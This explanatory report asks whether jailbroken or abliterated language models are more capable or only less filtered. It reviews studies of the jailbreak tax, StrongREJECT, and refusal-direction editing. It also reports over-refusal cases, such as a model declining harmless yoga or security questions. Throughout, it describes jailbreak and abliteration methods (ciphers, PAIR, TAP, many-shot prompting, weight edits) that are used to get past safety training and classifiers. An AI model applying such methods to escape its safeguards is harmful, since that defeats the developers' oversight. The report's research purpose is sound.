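# Are Jailbroken AI Models More Capable, or Only Less Filtered?

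## What filtering and capability mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. People also share "uncensored" copies of models, altered so that they rarely refuse anything. Many users believe that a jailbroken or uncensored model is also smarter, because safety training had been hiding part of its intelligence. This report examines whether they are right.

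Most researchers who have measured the effect of jailbreaking on ability found no gain. Many of the methods that remove refusals also reduce the model's ability.

A model that answers every question on a test will usually outscore one that declines some of them, even if it is no better at the subject. A jailbroken model can therefore seem more capable when it is only less filtered. To tell the two apart, we need to know where refusals come from and what goes into a test score.

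### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

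The later stages are called post-training. In instruction training, developers show the model example conversations and reward replies that people or other models rate highly, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Many developers also train the model on problems with checkable answers until it writes out a long chain of thought before it replies. The result is called a reasoning model. Because post-training adds ability as well as shaping behavior, a base model is a poor substitute for "the same model without the filter".

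Safety training teaches a model to refuse. In its simplest form, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on a small, chosen set of examples, each pairing a harmful request with a polite refusal. The same method can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to make Meta's LLaMA 3.1 70B refuse grade-school mathematics, and the model then refused 95.5% of the problems. Safety work can also start before post-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models given such interventions at different points in pretraining, and those given them earlier complied more readily with harmless requests afterwards.

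Classifiers add another layer of filtering. They are programs separate from the model that read the user's prompt and the model's reply and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the primary safeguard in deployed products. A classifier is a filter in the everyday sense, because the model may have written a full answer that the user never sees. A refusal, by contrast, is written by the model itself, and there is no finished answer being withheld.

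Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells one model in two forms, which illustrate the difference between filtering and capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. For an earlier release, Fable 5, the company reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). Relaxing the outer safeguards does not undo safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

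### Four ways past a refusal

A jailbreak prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the numbers set during training. Any ability the model shows under a jailbreak must therefore have been there already. Some jailbreaks rewrite or encode the question, so that the model has to decipher it before answering, while others leave the question intact and surround it with other text. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 used ciphers. It remains unclear how much of its ability a model can still use when answering a jailbreak prompt.

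In many chat models, the requests a model refuses differ from those it answers along one direction in its internal activations, called the refusal direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) defines abliteration as a weight edit that needs no fine-tuning, unlike earlier attacks, which trained models on harmful data. The model uses the same weights for every harmless task, so the edit can also make it worse at those.

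The older method is to retrain the model to comply by fine-tuning it on further examples until it answers. Dolphin's maker retrained the open model Mixtral 8×7B this way to remove its safety fine-tuning. The term "uncensored" loosely covers both retrained and abliterated models, but the difference matters when their scores change. Retraining adds new data, which may teach the model something or overwrite something it had learned, so a better score afterward doesn't necessarily mean that safety training had been hiding an ability.

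Developers can avoid jailbreaking by testing a helpful-only model, a version they train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic describes its own as a version from the training process that "does not include any safeguards", and used one to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign. A helpful-only model has no refusal training to undo, so a poorly written prompt or a crude edit to the model can't distort the comparison. Outsiders rarely get access to one. Nikolić and colleagues closed their paper by asking developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions. In the meantime, they made their own substitute by measuring a model before they taught it to refuse mathematics or biology questions, and using that result as the baseline.

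### Willingness and capability

Capability is how well a model does a task when it tries to do it. Willingness is whether it tries at all. An ordinary test score, which counts a refusal as a wrong answer, multiplies the two together:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, refuses 200 of them and gets 80% of the other 800 right. It answers 640 correctly, so its score is 64%. Now suppose someone removes the refusals.

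| Version of the model | Questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 of 1,000 | 80% | 64% |
| No refusals, ability unchanged | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| No refusals, ability reduced | 0 | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, the score rises by 16 percentage points although the model has gained no new ability. In the bottom row, the model has become worse at the task, but its score still rises by 6 points. The total score rises whenever removing refusals lowers accuracy by a smaller fraction than the original refusal rate. This model originally refused 20% of the questions, so its accuracy could fall by almost a fifth, to just above 64%, and its score would still rise.

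Multiple-choice tests make this worse because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If our model kept its 640 correct answers and guessed on the 200 questions it used to refuse, it would get about 50 more right and score 69%.

The formula can also mislead because a model does not refuse at random. Suppose the 200 refused questions were harder, and the model would have got only 60% of them right. Once it answers everything, it has 640 plus 120 correct answers, or 76%. Its accuracy on answered questions has dropped from 80% to 76%, even though it has lost no capability. Comparing both versions on the same questions avoids this problem, as does using a subject where the original refuses almost nothing. On school mathematics, a normal model's refusal rate is close to zero, so the formula is practically the same as plain accuracy, and a change in the score must come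 from something other than willingness to answer.

An experiment by Nikolić and colleagues on LLaMA 3.1 70B shows how much the two quantities can differ. The model originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school math problems. If it then refuses 95.5% of them and solves the rest as well as before, the formula gives it a score of about 4%. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model could not do arithmetic. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to answer again, it largely kept its original accuracy. In this case, the refusals had hidden the model's ability, and removing them revealed that ability without adding to it.

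The opposite confusion has been common in jailbreak research. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) complained that many papers counted a jailbreak as a success whenever the model failed to refuse. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried to reproduce it, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic grader that only searched for refusal phrases rated replies an average of 0.48 higher than human graders did. Their own grader gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages scores for how specific and how convincing the reply is, which adapts the formula above to questions without an answer key.

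Young makes the same point about edited models, writing that "Compliance is also not competence". In one experiment that Young cites, an edit of this general kind more than quadrupled a model's rate of unsafe compliance, from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.50.

For losses under a jailbreak prompt, the usual measure is the jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when it answers under the prompt:

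jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy

The baseline is the same model with no jailbreak and no edit. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the loss is 10 percentage points, but the tax is the relative loss, 12.5%. Papers switch between the two units, and the relative figure always looks larger. They also differ in which questions they count. Nikolić and colleagues compute jailbroken accuracy only over the questions the model answered, so refusals don't add to the tax. Zhu and colleagues divide by all the questions in the test, so a leftover refusal would look like lost ability, but this problem should be small because they used harmless biology questions.

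### The tests, and how much of a difference is noise

Five benchmarks, or standard tests, come up again and again in this research.

- MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, from the sciences to law.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search does not easily give the answer.
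- WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons, without asking for anything dangerous outright.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that tempt people into a popular misconception.

The benchmarks are sensitive to different kinds of damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) treats GSM8K as especially sensitive because an error in one step of a calculation can make the final answer wrong, whereas a drop on MMLU would suggest damage to stored knowledge or its retrieval. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering, rather than answering at once, raised models' scores by 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on the biology part of WMDP, which tests recall almost exclusively. TruthfulQA differs from the other benchmarks because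 a model can know the correct answer and still repeat a myth. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) accordingly treats a lower TruthfulQA score as a loss of truthfulness, separately from the general tests of capability.

Every score from these tests is also an estimate, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 198), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. On MMLU, with some 14,000 questions, the standard error at the same accuracy is under half a point. A 2-point rise or fall after an edit may therefore be worth investigating on MMLU,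 but on GPQA Diamond it is very weak evidence of a real change.

Two versions of one model normally answer the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the questions where their results differ. Suppose an edit changes the outcome on 20 of the 198 questions, 12 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The edited model is then ahead by 4 questions, or 2 points. If each of those 20 changes were equally likely to go either way, one version would typically lead by about 4.5 questions (the square root of 20), so a lead of 4 is no evidence of improvement.

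Running the same test many times only partly reduces the uncertainty in its score. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each of the 70 tasks in a scientific benchmark called Terminal-Bench-Science and still reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. A given model solves most of those tasks either nearly always or nearly never, so the uncertainty comes mainly from which tasks the benchmark includes.

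On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a related benchmark of 66 tasks, the same document reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Mythos, the less restricted version, leads by 5.1 points. That is roughly two standard errors of the difference, about where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But the two versions have identical weights, so the lead cannot reflect extra ability in Mythos. Fable's safeguards may have blocked some of the tasks, and chance may explain part of the remaining gap.

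## Three views of what happens when safety behaviour is removed

People who use or study models without refusals explain the models' behaviour in three ways. The unlocking view is that safety training removed or suppressed some of the model's ability, and undoing that training restores it. The filter view is that the model's abilities stay the same and it only refuses less. The damage view is that the prompt or edit that stops the refusals also disrupts the rest of the model, so its work gets worse.

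### The unlocking view

Safety training teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, some of which the model also uses for arithmetic or coding, so the training could make it worse at those tasks. It could also make the model more cautious in general, so that it hedges or stops short even on harmless tasks. People who hold the unlocking view expect that undoing the training would reverse both effects.

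The idea had reached the press by 2023. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* pointed to Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which ranked near the top of a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also cited Sébastien Bubeck, a lead author of Microsoft's paper on an early GPT-4, who said the model's drawings of a unicorn got much worse after safety training. Neither example tests the effect of removing safety training. Wizard-Vicuna's maker fine-tuned it on data with the refusals stripped out, as *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts, and we can't tell from its rank how the same model would have scored with the refusals left in. Bubeck described a loss during safety training, which doesn't show that reversing the training would improve the model.

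Researchers have measured such losses more carefully. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training lowered reasoning models' accuracy on three benchmarks, and concludes that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes this loss in its definition of a safety tax, saying that training on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the worry about such losses to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

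Some users report gains on harmless work. In *abliterated version works better, wait, what?*, a Hugging Face discussion of an abliterated coding model, zekses wrote that the model seemed to give more natural results than an unedited copy. When someone replied that this was surely the point of removing restrictions, zekses answered that the model seemed to work better "even in scenarios where censorship theoretically shouldn't be happening". This goes well beyond claiming that the model refuses less, but it rests on one person's impression, with no scores.

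Another user, whw2026, did collect scores, comparing an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 4 with the original on seven benchmarks in *The benchmark of this version*. whw2026 concluded that the edited model "appears to be smarter overall". It scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on three. The largest gain was 12.9 percentage points on GSM8K, and the largest loss was 8 points on GPQA Diamond. Another user replied, "Perhaps the safety tax is not a myth." whw2026 warned that the samples were small and the prompts badly suited to the tests, and suggested that the edited model might just cope better with bad prompts.

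Jim Lai, who publishes edited models as "grimjim", gives the clearest statement of the unlocking view by a named developer. *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025) presents Lai's newer form of abliteration, which is meant to disturb the weights less. Lai's edited version of Gemma 3 12B scored 21.33 on NatInt, a leaderboard metric that Lai treats as a measure of reasoning, while the original scored 18.72. Citing *Safety Tax*, Lai wrote that removing safety constraints "may unlock latent reasoning capabilities that were suppressed by safety mechanisms", but added that the idea needed more investigation.

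This explanation doesn't easily account for one of Lai's own results. A standard abliteration of the same model did almost as well on the leaderboard's main score for uncensored models (32.08, against 32.61 for the newer edit), but its NatInt score was 18.64, about the same as the original's. If refusal training had been holding the model's reasoning back, the standard edit should have helped too. Perhaps it did, but because it is cruder, it also caused enough damage to cancel the gain. Results from one model on one benchmark aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

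The unlocking view also assumes that safety training suppresses abilities but leaves them in the weights, where a prompt or an edit can reach them. A lower score after safety training doesn't show this, because the training could instead have destroyed the ability. Suppose safety training overwrites some of the weights that a model used for algebra. A jailbreak prompt can't restore them, because it changes no weights. Abliteration is unlikely to restore them either, because it only deletes a direction. Nikolić and colleagues likewise argue that if alignment had reduced a model's capabilities, no jailbreak could recover them.

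### The filter view

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the best-known case that refusal is separate from ability. They found a single direction controlling refusal in each of 13 open chat models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Deleting the direction largely stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. They wrote that deleting the direction "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities".

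The edit uses no examples of harmful answers and no retraining, so any information the edited model has about a forbidden subject was there before the edit. This is strong evidence that safety training teaches a model to refuse without removing the underlying knowledge, at least for the subjects it refuses.

Research on how safety training works inside a model supports the same view. In one study that Young cites, preference training left a model's ability to write toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. In another, the weights critical to safety made up only about 3% of the total and were separate from those that matter for general usefulness. If that holds widely, safety training uses up little of the capacity a model needs for other work.

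On most standard benchmarks, Arditi and colleagues found little difference between the edited models and the originals. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the edited models consistently did worse. Their explanation, which is compatible with the filter view, is that TruthfulQA asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. These are close to the subjects that models refuse, so it's not surprising that removing refusal changes the answers.

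Zhu and colleagues take a position close to the filter view, but only for the most advanced jailbreak prompts. They found that an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking barely degraded the model's answers. The attack targets the separate classifier that screens conversations, so it doesn't have to change anything inside the model. They suggest that the model can ignore the added text and answer the question as usual.

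### The damage view

According to Souly and colleagues, jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training "tend to reduce its capabilities". To keep refusals from affecting the results, they sent jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model that already answered forbidden requests, and put harmless exam questions inside jailbreak prompts for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

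A jailbreak prompt could plausibly make a model less accurate by giving it more to do. A model that receives a question in cipher has to decode it, keep track of the instructions around it and solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra work competes with multi-step reasoning, and that small errors then build up from one step to the next, though they did not test this directly. A prompt that rewrites the question can also lose part of it.

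An edit doesn't affect the question in this way, but it can do other harm. Researchers estimate the refusal direction by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Young explains that this estimate also picks up some of the activity that harmless requests produce, and that deleting the estimated direction can change the strength of signals elsewhere in the model. The developer of the edited Gemma 4 copy in *The benchmark of this version* accepted part of this, saying in the discussion that simple abliteration "degrades the model more than is usually admitted".

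*I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* describes a test of whether better editing could solve the problem. A popular abliterated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had lost 7.0 percentage points on TruthfulQA. The post's writer expected about three quarters of the loss to come from crude editing, but a more careful edit recovered only 0.9 points. "The cost tracks removing refusal at all," the writer concluded. The result is good evidence against blaming the loss on carelessness, but TruthfulQA is also the benchmark most likely to change if the filter view is right, so the test reveals little about damage to mathematics or coding.

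A stronger reason to doubt that abliteration removes only refusals comes from a task that the original models never refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated copies make 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Given the same evidence, the abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. Fafuła concluded that an edited model is "not the base model minus refusals". None of the models predicted the market with any skill, so the experiment shows a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. This contradicts the strictest version of the filter view, in which only refusal changes.

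### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about three comparisons.

| View | Harmless tasks the original never refused | Tasks the original refused | Comparison with a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | Scores go up | Scores go up, with better answers than the original's general ability would suggest | The original is weaker, and removing refusals closes the gap |
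| Filter | Scores stay flat | Scores go up because the model now answers | All versions are equally good at what they attempt |
| Damage | Scores go down | Scores usually go up from near zero, but the answers are poor | The jailbroken or edited model is weaker |

Tasks that a model refuses are the least useful for telling the three views apart, though they attract the most attention. Scores on them usually rise once the model starts answering, even if its ability has fallen, so all three views allow for a gain. To choose between the views, we would need to know how many questions the model could have answered correctly with no refusals and no interference.

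A helpful-only model, which never had safety training, can show how much that training lowered capability, provided the rest of its training was the same. Suppose it scores 82% on a mathematics test that no version refuses, while the ordinary safety-trained model scores 80%. Safety training then lowered the score by 2 points, so removing it could unlock at most 2 points. If a copy edited to remove the safety behaviour scores 82%, the result fits the unlocking view. If it scores 74%, the editing damaged it. If it scores 86%, the unlocking view can explain at most 2 of the 6 points gained, and the rest must have another cause, such as new training data or a difference in how the test was run.

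Without the helpful-only model, a flat result is ambiguous. The change in score on a harmless task is the ability returned minus the damage done:

change in score = ability returned − damage done

On the filter view, the edit restores and destroys almost no ability, so the score stays at 80%. But the score would also stay at 80% if the edit restored 2 points of ability and destroyed 2 points elsewhere. If the helpful-only model also scores 80%, that second explanation is mostly ruled out, because there was no loss for the edit to reverse.

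### Why each view can be right about a different method

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all ways of removing safety behaviour as one operation. Writing a prompt in cipher and editing the model's weights both stop it from refusing, but they have little else in common, and there is no reason to expect them to affect its ability in the same way.

The damage view fits prompts that encode or rewrite the question, particularly when the model is weak. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues measured an average relative performance loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. The filter view fits better when the prompt leaves the question intact and the model is strong enough to ignore the rest of the prompt. Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreak methods used on the same model were "far from equal" in how well they preserved its ability.

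Different benchmarks can support different views of the same edit. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports on the same copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads. Its MMLU score was only 0.7 percentage points below the original's, a difference that may be noise. Taken alone, that result would suggest that the edit had removed a filter. But the copy also lost 6 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, depending on the scoring method, which would suggest that the edit had damaged the model. Young also notes that abliteration tools differ widely in how much ability the edited models keep.

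The unlocking view is most likely to be right about models that lost measurable ability during safety training and then went through a process that could restore it. Retraining is more likely than a prompt to restore ability because it can rebuild a skill as well as uncover one. This also makes a gain after retraining harder to interpret.

Over-refusal probably explains some of what users notice. A programmer whose model keeps declining harmless questions about computer security will find an abliterated copy far more useful. The filter view fully explains this improvement, because the original model was already able to answer those questions. It doesn't explain zekses's impression that a model improved on tasks where it had nothing to refuse, so such claims deserve a proper test.

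### Where the views part

The three views predict different effects of jailbreak prompts on the quality of a model's answers. On the filter view, a model should answer a question equally well with or without the jailbreak prompt. On the damage view, it should answer worse with the prompt. A reliable improvement on harmless questions would be strong evidence for the unlocking view, because a prompt adds no ability to the weights. However, researchers would first have to check that the prompt wasn't just giving the model useful advice about how to work.

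The effect may also depend on how strong the model is. If most of the damage comes from having to decode a strange prompt, better models should be less affected, and the filter view will become more accurate over time. When developers argue that a model is safe to release, Zhu and colleagues advise them not to count on a jailbroken version giving poor help to people who want to do harm.

When a model's weights have been edited, the views differ on how well it will do harmless tasks that the original model was already willing to do. The filter view predicts no change beyond noise, though it can allow for exceptions on subjects close to those the model refuses, such as some in TruthfulQA. A consistent fall in mathematics or coding performance would be much harder to reconcile with this view.

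The unlocking view also holds only if safety training reduced the model's performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the measured drop in performance after safety training. This definition is useful because it leaves open whether any given model has lost performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that several research groups are trying to reduce the loss, for example by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. Where such methods succeed, a jailbreak has little lost performance to restore. Nikolić and colleagues argue that any tax in their experiments was at most small, since the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy. However, they had mostly taught models to refuse a single subject, which is far narrower than a developer's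 full safety training.

Finally, the views differ on why some edited models score higher. Lai's 21.33 on NatInt could reflect recovered reasoning, as Lai suggests, but it could also reflect fewer refusals on the test, noise, or an incidental improvement in following the test's format. A higher score supports the unlocking view only if it appears on questions the original model was already answering, and only after the other causes are ruled out.

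## Do jailbreak prompts make answers better or worse?

In tests on models released in 2023 and 2024, jailbreak prompts left the quality of answers about the same or lowered it, sometimes drastically. Neither of the two main studies reports a jailbreak that reliably improved answers. Researchers were slow to notice the losses because many early jailbreak papers checked only whether the model had refused.

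### The trouble with early success rates

The simplest way to score a jailbreak is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the jailbreak as successful if none appear, so even gibberish passes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how misleading the count can be. They tried eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in several ways. One jailbreak translates the request into a language that models have seen little of. By the phrase search, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model given stricter instructions, to judge how specific and convincing each reply was, counted only 4 successes, or 2.7%. The jailbreak ranked first of the eight by the phrase search and last by the language model's scoring. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies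 from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had just translated the request back into English.

Success rates also depend on how many tries a jailbreak gets. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting past the refusal, a paper that allows 90 tries and counts a success when at least one works can report a success rate of about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰).

Reading the answers is better than counting refusals, but harmful answers are hard to grade. Only an expert can judge whether weapon instructions would work, and nobody should test them. Nikolić and colleagues point out that even an expert would not know how well the same model would have answered if there had been no refusal to bypass. A poor answer could mean that the jailbreak made it worse, or that the model could not have answered well anyway. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 37 jailbreak studies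 from 2022 onwards and concluded that the lack of grading criteria for each question had produced misleading results.

### StrongREJECT, the first test of answer quality

Souly and colleagues built a benchmark called StrongREJECT to measure how much useful information jailbreaks obtain. It has 313 forbidden questions, which they chose so that a person with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour. That makes the replies easier to check. The grader, a language model, marks each reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, then rescales both marks to run from 0 to 1:

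score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Suppose a reply isn't a refusal and gets 4 out of 5 for being specific and 2 out of 5 for being convincing. The rescaled marks are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is their average, 0.5. A reply that isn't a refusal but gets the lowest mark on both scores zero, the same as a refusal. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies. The grader's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average.

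By this measure, most jailbreaks did much worse than their inventors had reported. Of the 37 that Souly and colleagues tried on OpenAI's GPT-4o, only two averaged more than 0.5. But a low average could come from refusals as well as bad answers.

The experiments on Dolphin and GPT-4o controlled for the models' willingness to answer. Souly and colleagues tested each jailbreak on Dolphin with all 313 forbidden questions and on GPT-4o with 171 harmless MMLU questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often got past the refusals of three ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most.

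The direction of this trend is more certain than its size. At 80% accuracy, a score on 171 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two jailbreaks could easily be due to chance. A trend across 37 jailbreaks is harder to explain that way.

A more serious weakness is that Souly and colleagues measured how well each jailbreak got past refusals with the phrase search, which they criticise elsewhere in the paper. If a prompt in a strange encoding makes a model produce nonsense, the jailbreak looks very effective because the nonsense contains few refusal phrases, and the model's exam score also falls sharply. Part of the trend may therefore come only from prompts that confuse the model. The losses in quality are still real, because refusals can't explain them.

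### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

StrongREJECT relies on a language model to rate how convincing answers are. Nikolić and colleagues wanted answers they could mark right or wrong, and a baseline showing what the same model could do when nothing made it refuse. Mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions provide both, but ordinary models already answer them, so the researchers had to make models refuse these questions before testing jailbreaks.

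The researchers used two methods to make Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models refuse questions on a subject. In the first, they forbade the subject in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. This alone made the 70B model refuse 99.6% of GSM8K math problems. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals.

For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite everyday GSM8K problems to be about topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, while keeping the numbers and answers the same. For example, a problem about adding apples might become one about adding bombs. Claude refused 92.8% of the resulting set, which they named EvilMath.

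Such a rewrite might by itself make a problem harder, either by garbling it or because problems about bombs are unusual. To control for this, Nikolić and colleagues paired each harmful-sounding problem with a harmless version about something equally unusual, such as unicorns or magic potions. They kept the harmful version only if the model could solve the harmless one. If a jailbroken model then got the bomb version wrong, the unusual subject was unlikely to be the reason.

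The researchers tried eight ways of getting past the refusals. Five leave the question unchanged. These include an instruction that cancels the ban and a second round of fine-tuning that undoes the first. The other three rewrite the question. MultiJail translates it, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword it.

The researchers then calculated the jailbreak tax for each method. Because the tax counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, a low tax does not make a jailbreak useful. For example, if a jailbreak gets answers to only 100 of 1,000 questions, but the model is as accurate on those 100 as it normally is on the whole set, the tax is zero. Many-shot jailbreaking, which leaves the question intact and puts many example exchanges before it, had one of the lowest taxes in the study but succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. The questions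 answered under a jailbreak that rarely succeeds might also be easier or harder than average, which would lower or raise the tax.

### How much accuracy the jailbreaks cost

The relative losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The table shows some results for LLaMA 3.1 70B with instructions in its system prompt to refuse mathematics. Nikolić and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, alongside GSM8K.

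| Questions | Way past the refusal | Baseline accuracy | Relative loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Countermanding instruction | 93.9% | About zero | About 94% |
| GSM8K | PAIR | 93.9% | 91% | About 8% |
| MATH, hardest level | MultiJail or TAP | 44.5% | More than 40% | Less than 27% |
| MATH, hardest level | PAIR | 44.5% | More than 80% | Less than 9% |

The PAIR jailbreak lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by about 85 percentage points. The model normally solves 15 of 16 problems, but with the jailbreak it solved about 1 in 12 while appearing to cooperate fully.

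Harder problems did not consistently suffer more. PAIR and TAP both did their worst damage on grade-school problems and not on the competition ones.

The losses were smaller for Claude 3.5 Haiku. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath problems, and the largest relative loss for any jailbreak was 26%. This test is the most realistic because the refusals came from Anthropic's own safety training.

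One example of such an error comes from a problem about a worker whose pay rises several times. The right answer is that he earns 20 kilograms more cargo than a colleague. The model solved the problem when the cargo was harmless. When a many-shot jailbreak got it to answer the drug-trafficking version, it split the shipments wrongly between the pay rates and arrived at 7 kilograms, in a detailed solution that a reader would have had no reason to doubt without checking the working.

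The simplest explanation for why rewriting the prompt did so much harm is that a rewrite can change the problem. If the rewriting model turns a question about watermelons into a story and leaves out a number, the target model may solve the new problem correctly and still give the wrong answer to the original. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in TAP, and in a separate version of PAIR, to leave the question alone and change only the text around it. TAP still caused one of the largest drops in accuracy on GSM8K. Either the rewriting model didn't always follow the instruction, or the added story was enough to cause mistakes.

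Souly and colleagues rank PAIR among the few jailbreaks that are effective on forbidden questions, but in the other study it nearly eliminated a model's ability to do arithmetic. I think the results differ mostly because the studies used different kinds of questions. Loose rewording changes the answer to a sum, while a loosely reworded request for an essay will still get an essay on roughly the right subject. Souly and colleagues' grader also doesn't look up facts, so a wrong answer can score well.

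The studies disagree more directly about whether more effective jailbreaks degrade answers more. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They tested far fewer jailbreaks, so they could have missed a weak trend. But the phrase search may have created part of the trend in the StrongREJECT results, and I would not rely on that trend to predict how much a particular jailbreak will degrade answers. Whether the prompt alters the question seems a better guide.

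Nikolić and colleagues also mention a contrary result from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, on which jailbroken models lost little ability. AgentHarm's makers tried only one jailbreak, so the result is consistent with a loss that varies from method to method.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhu and colleagues have since measured a much smaller average loss on Claude Opus 4.6. The 91% and 92% figures come from particular prompts on 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how a jailbreak would affect a current model.

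### Was the refusal training to blame?

One objection to this method is that teaching a model to refuse mathematics might also make it worse at mathematics. A jailbroken model would then score poorly even if the jailbreak did no harm.

For models that refused because of their system prompt, Nikolić and colleagues added text telling them to answer questions on the banned subject after all. Accuracy returned to normal on both mathematics and biology, so the large losses under PAIR must have come from PAIR, not from the system prompt. Retraining the models that had been fine-tuned to refuse so that they answered again had much the same effect.

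Nikolić and colleagues also tested the smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B on subjects it had not been made to refuse. On 1,425 MMLU questions in the social sciences and humanities, it scored 83.6% before any change, 84.6% after fine-tuning to refuse mathematics and 84.1% with a system prompt banning mathematics. When they made it refuse biology instead, it scored 88.5% on the easiest MATH problems before any change, 87.0% after fine-tuning and 91.2% with the system prompt. They found no significant difference in any of these comparisons.

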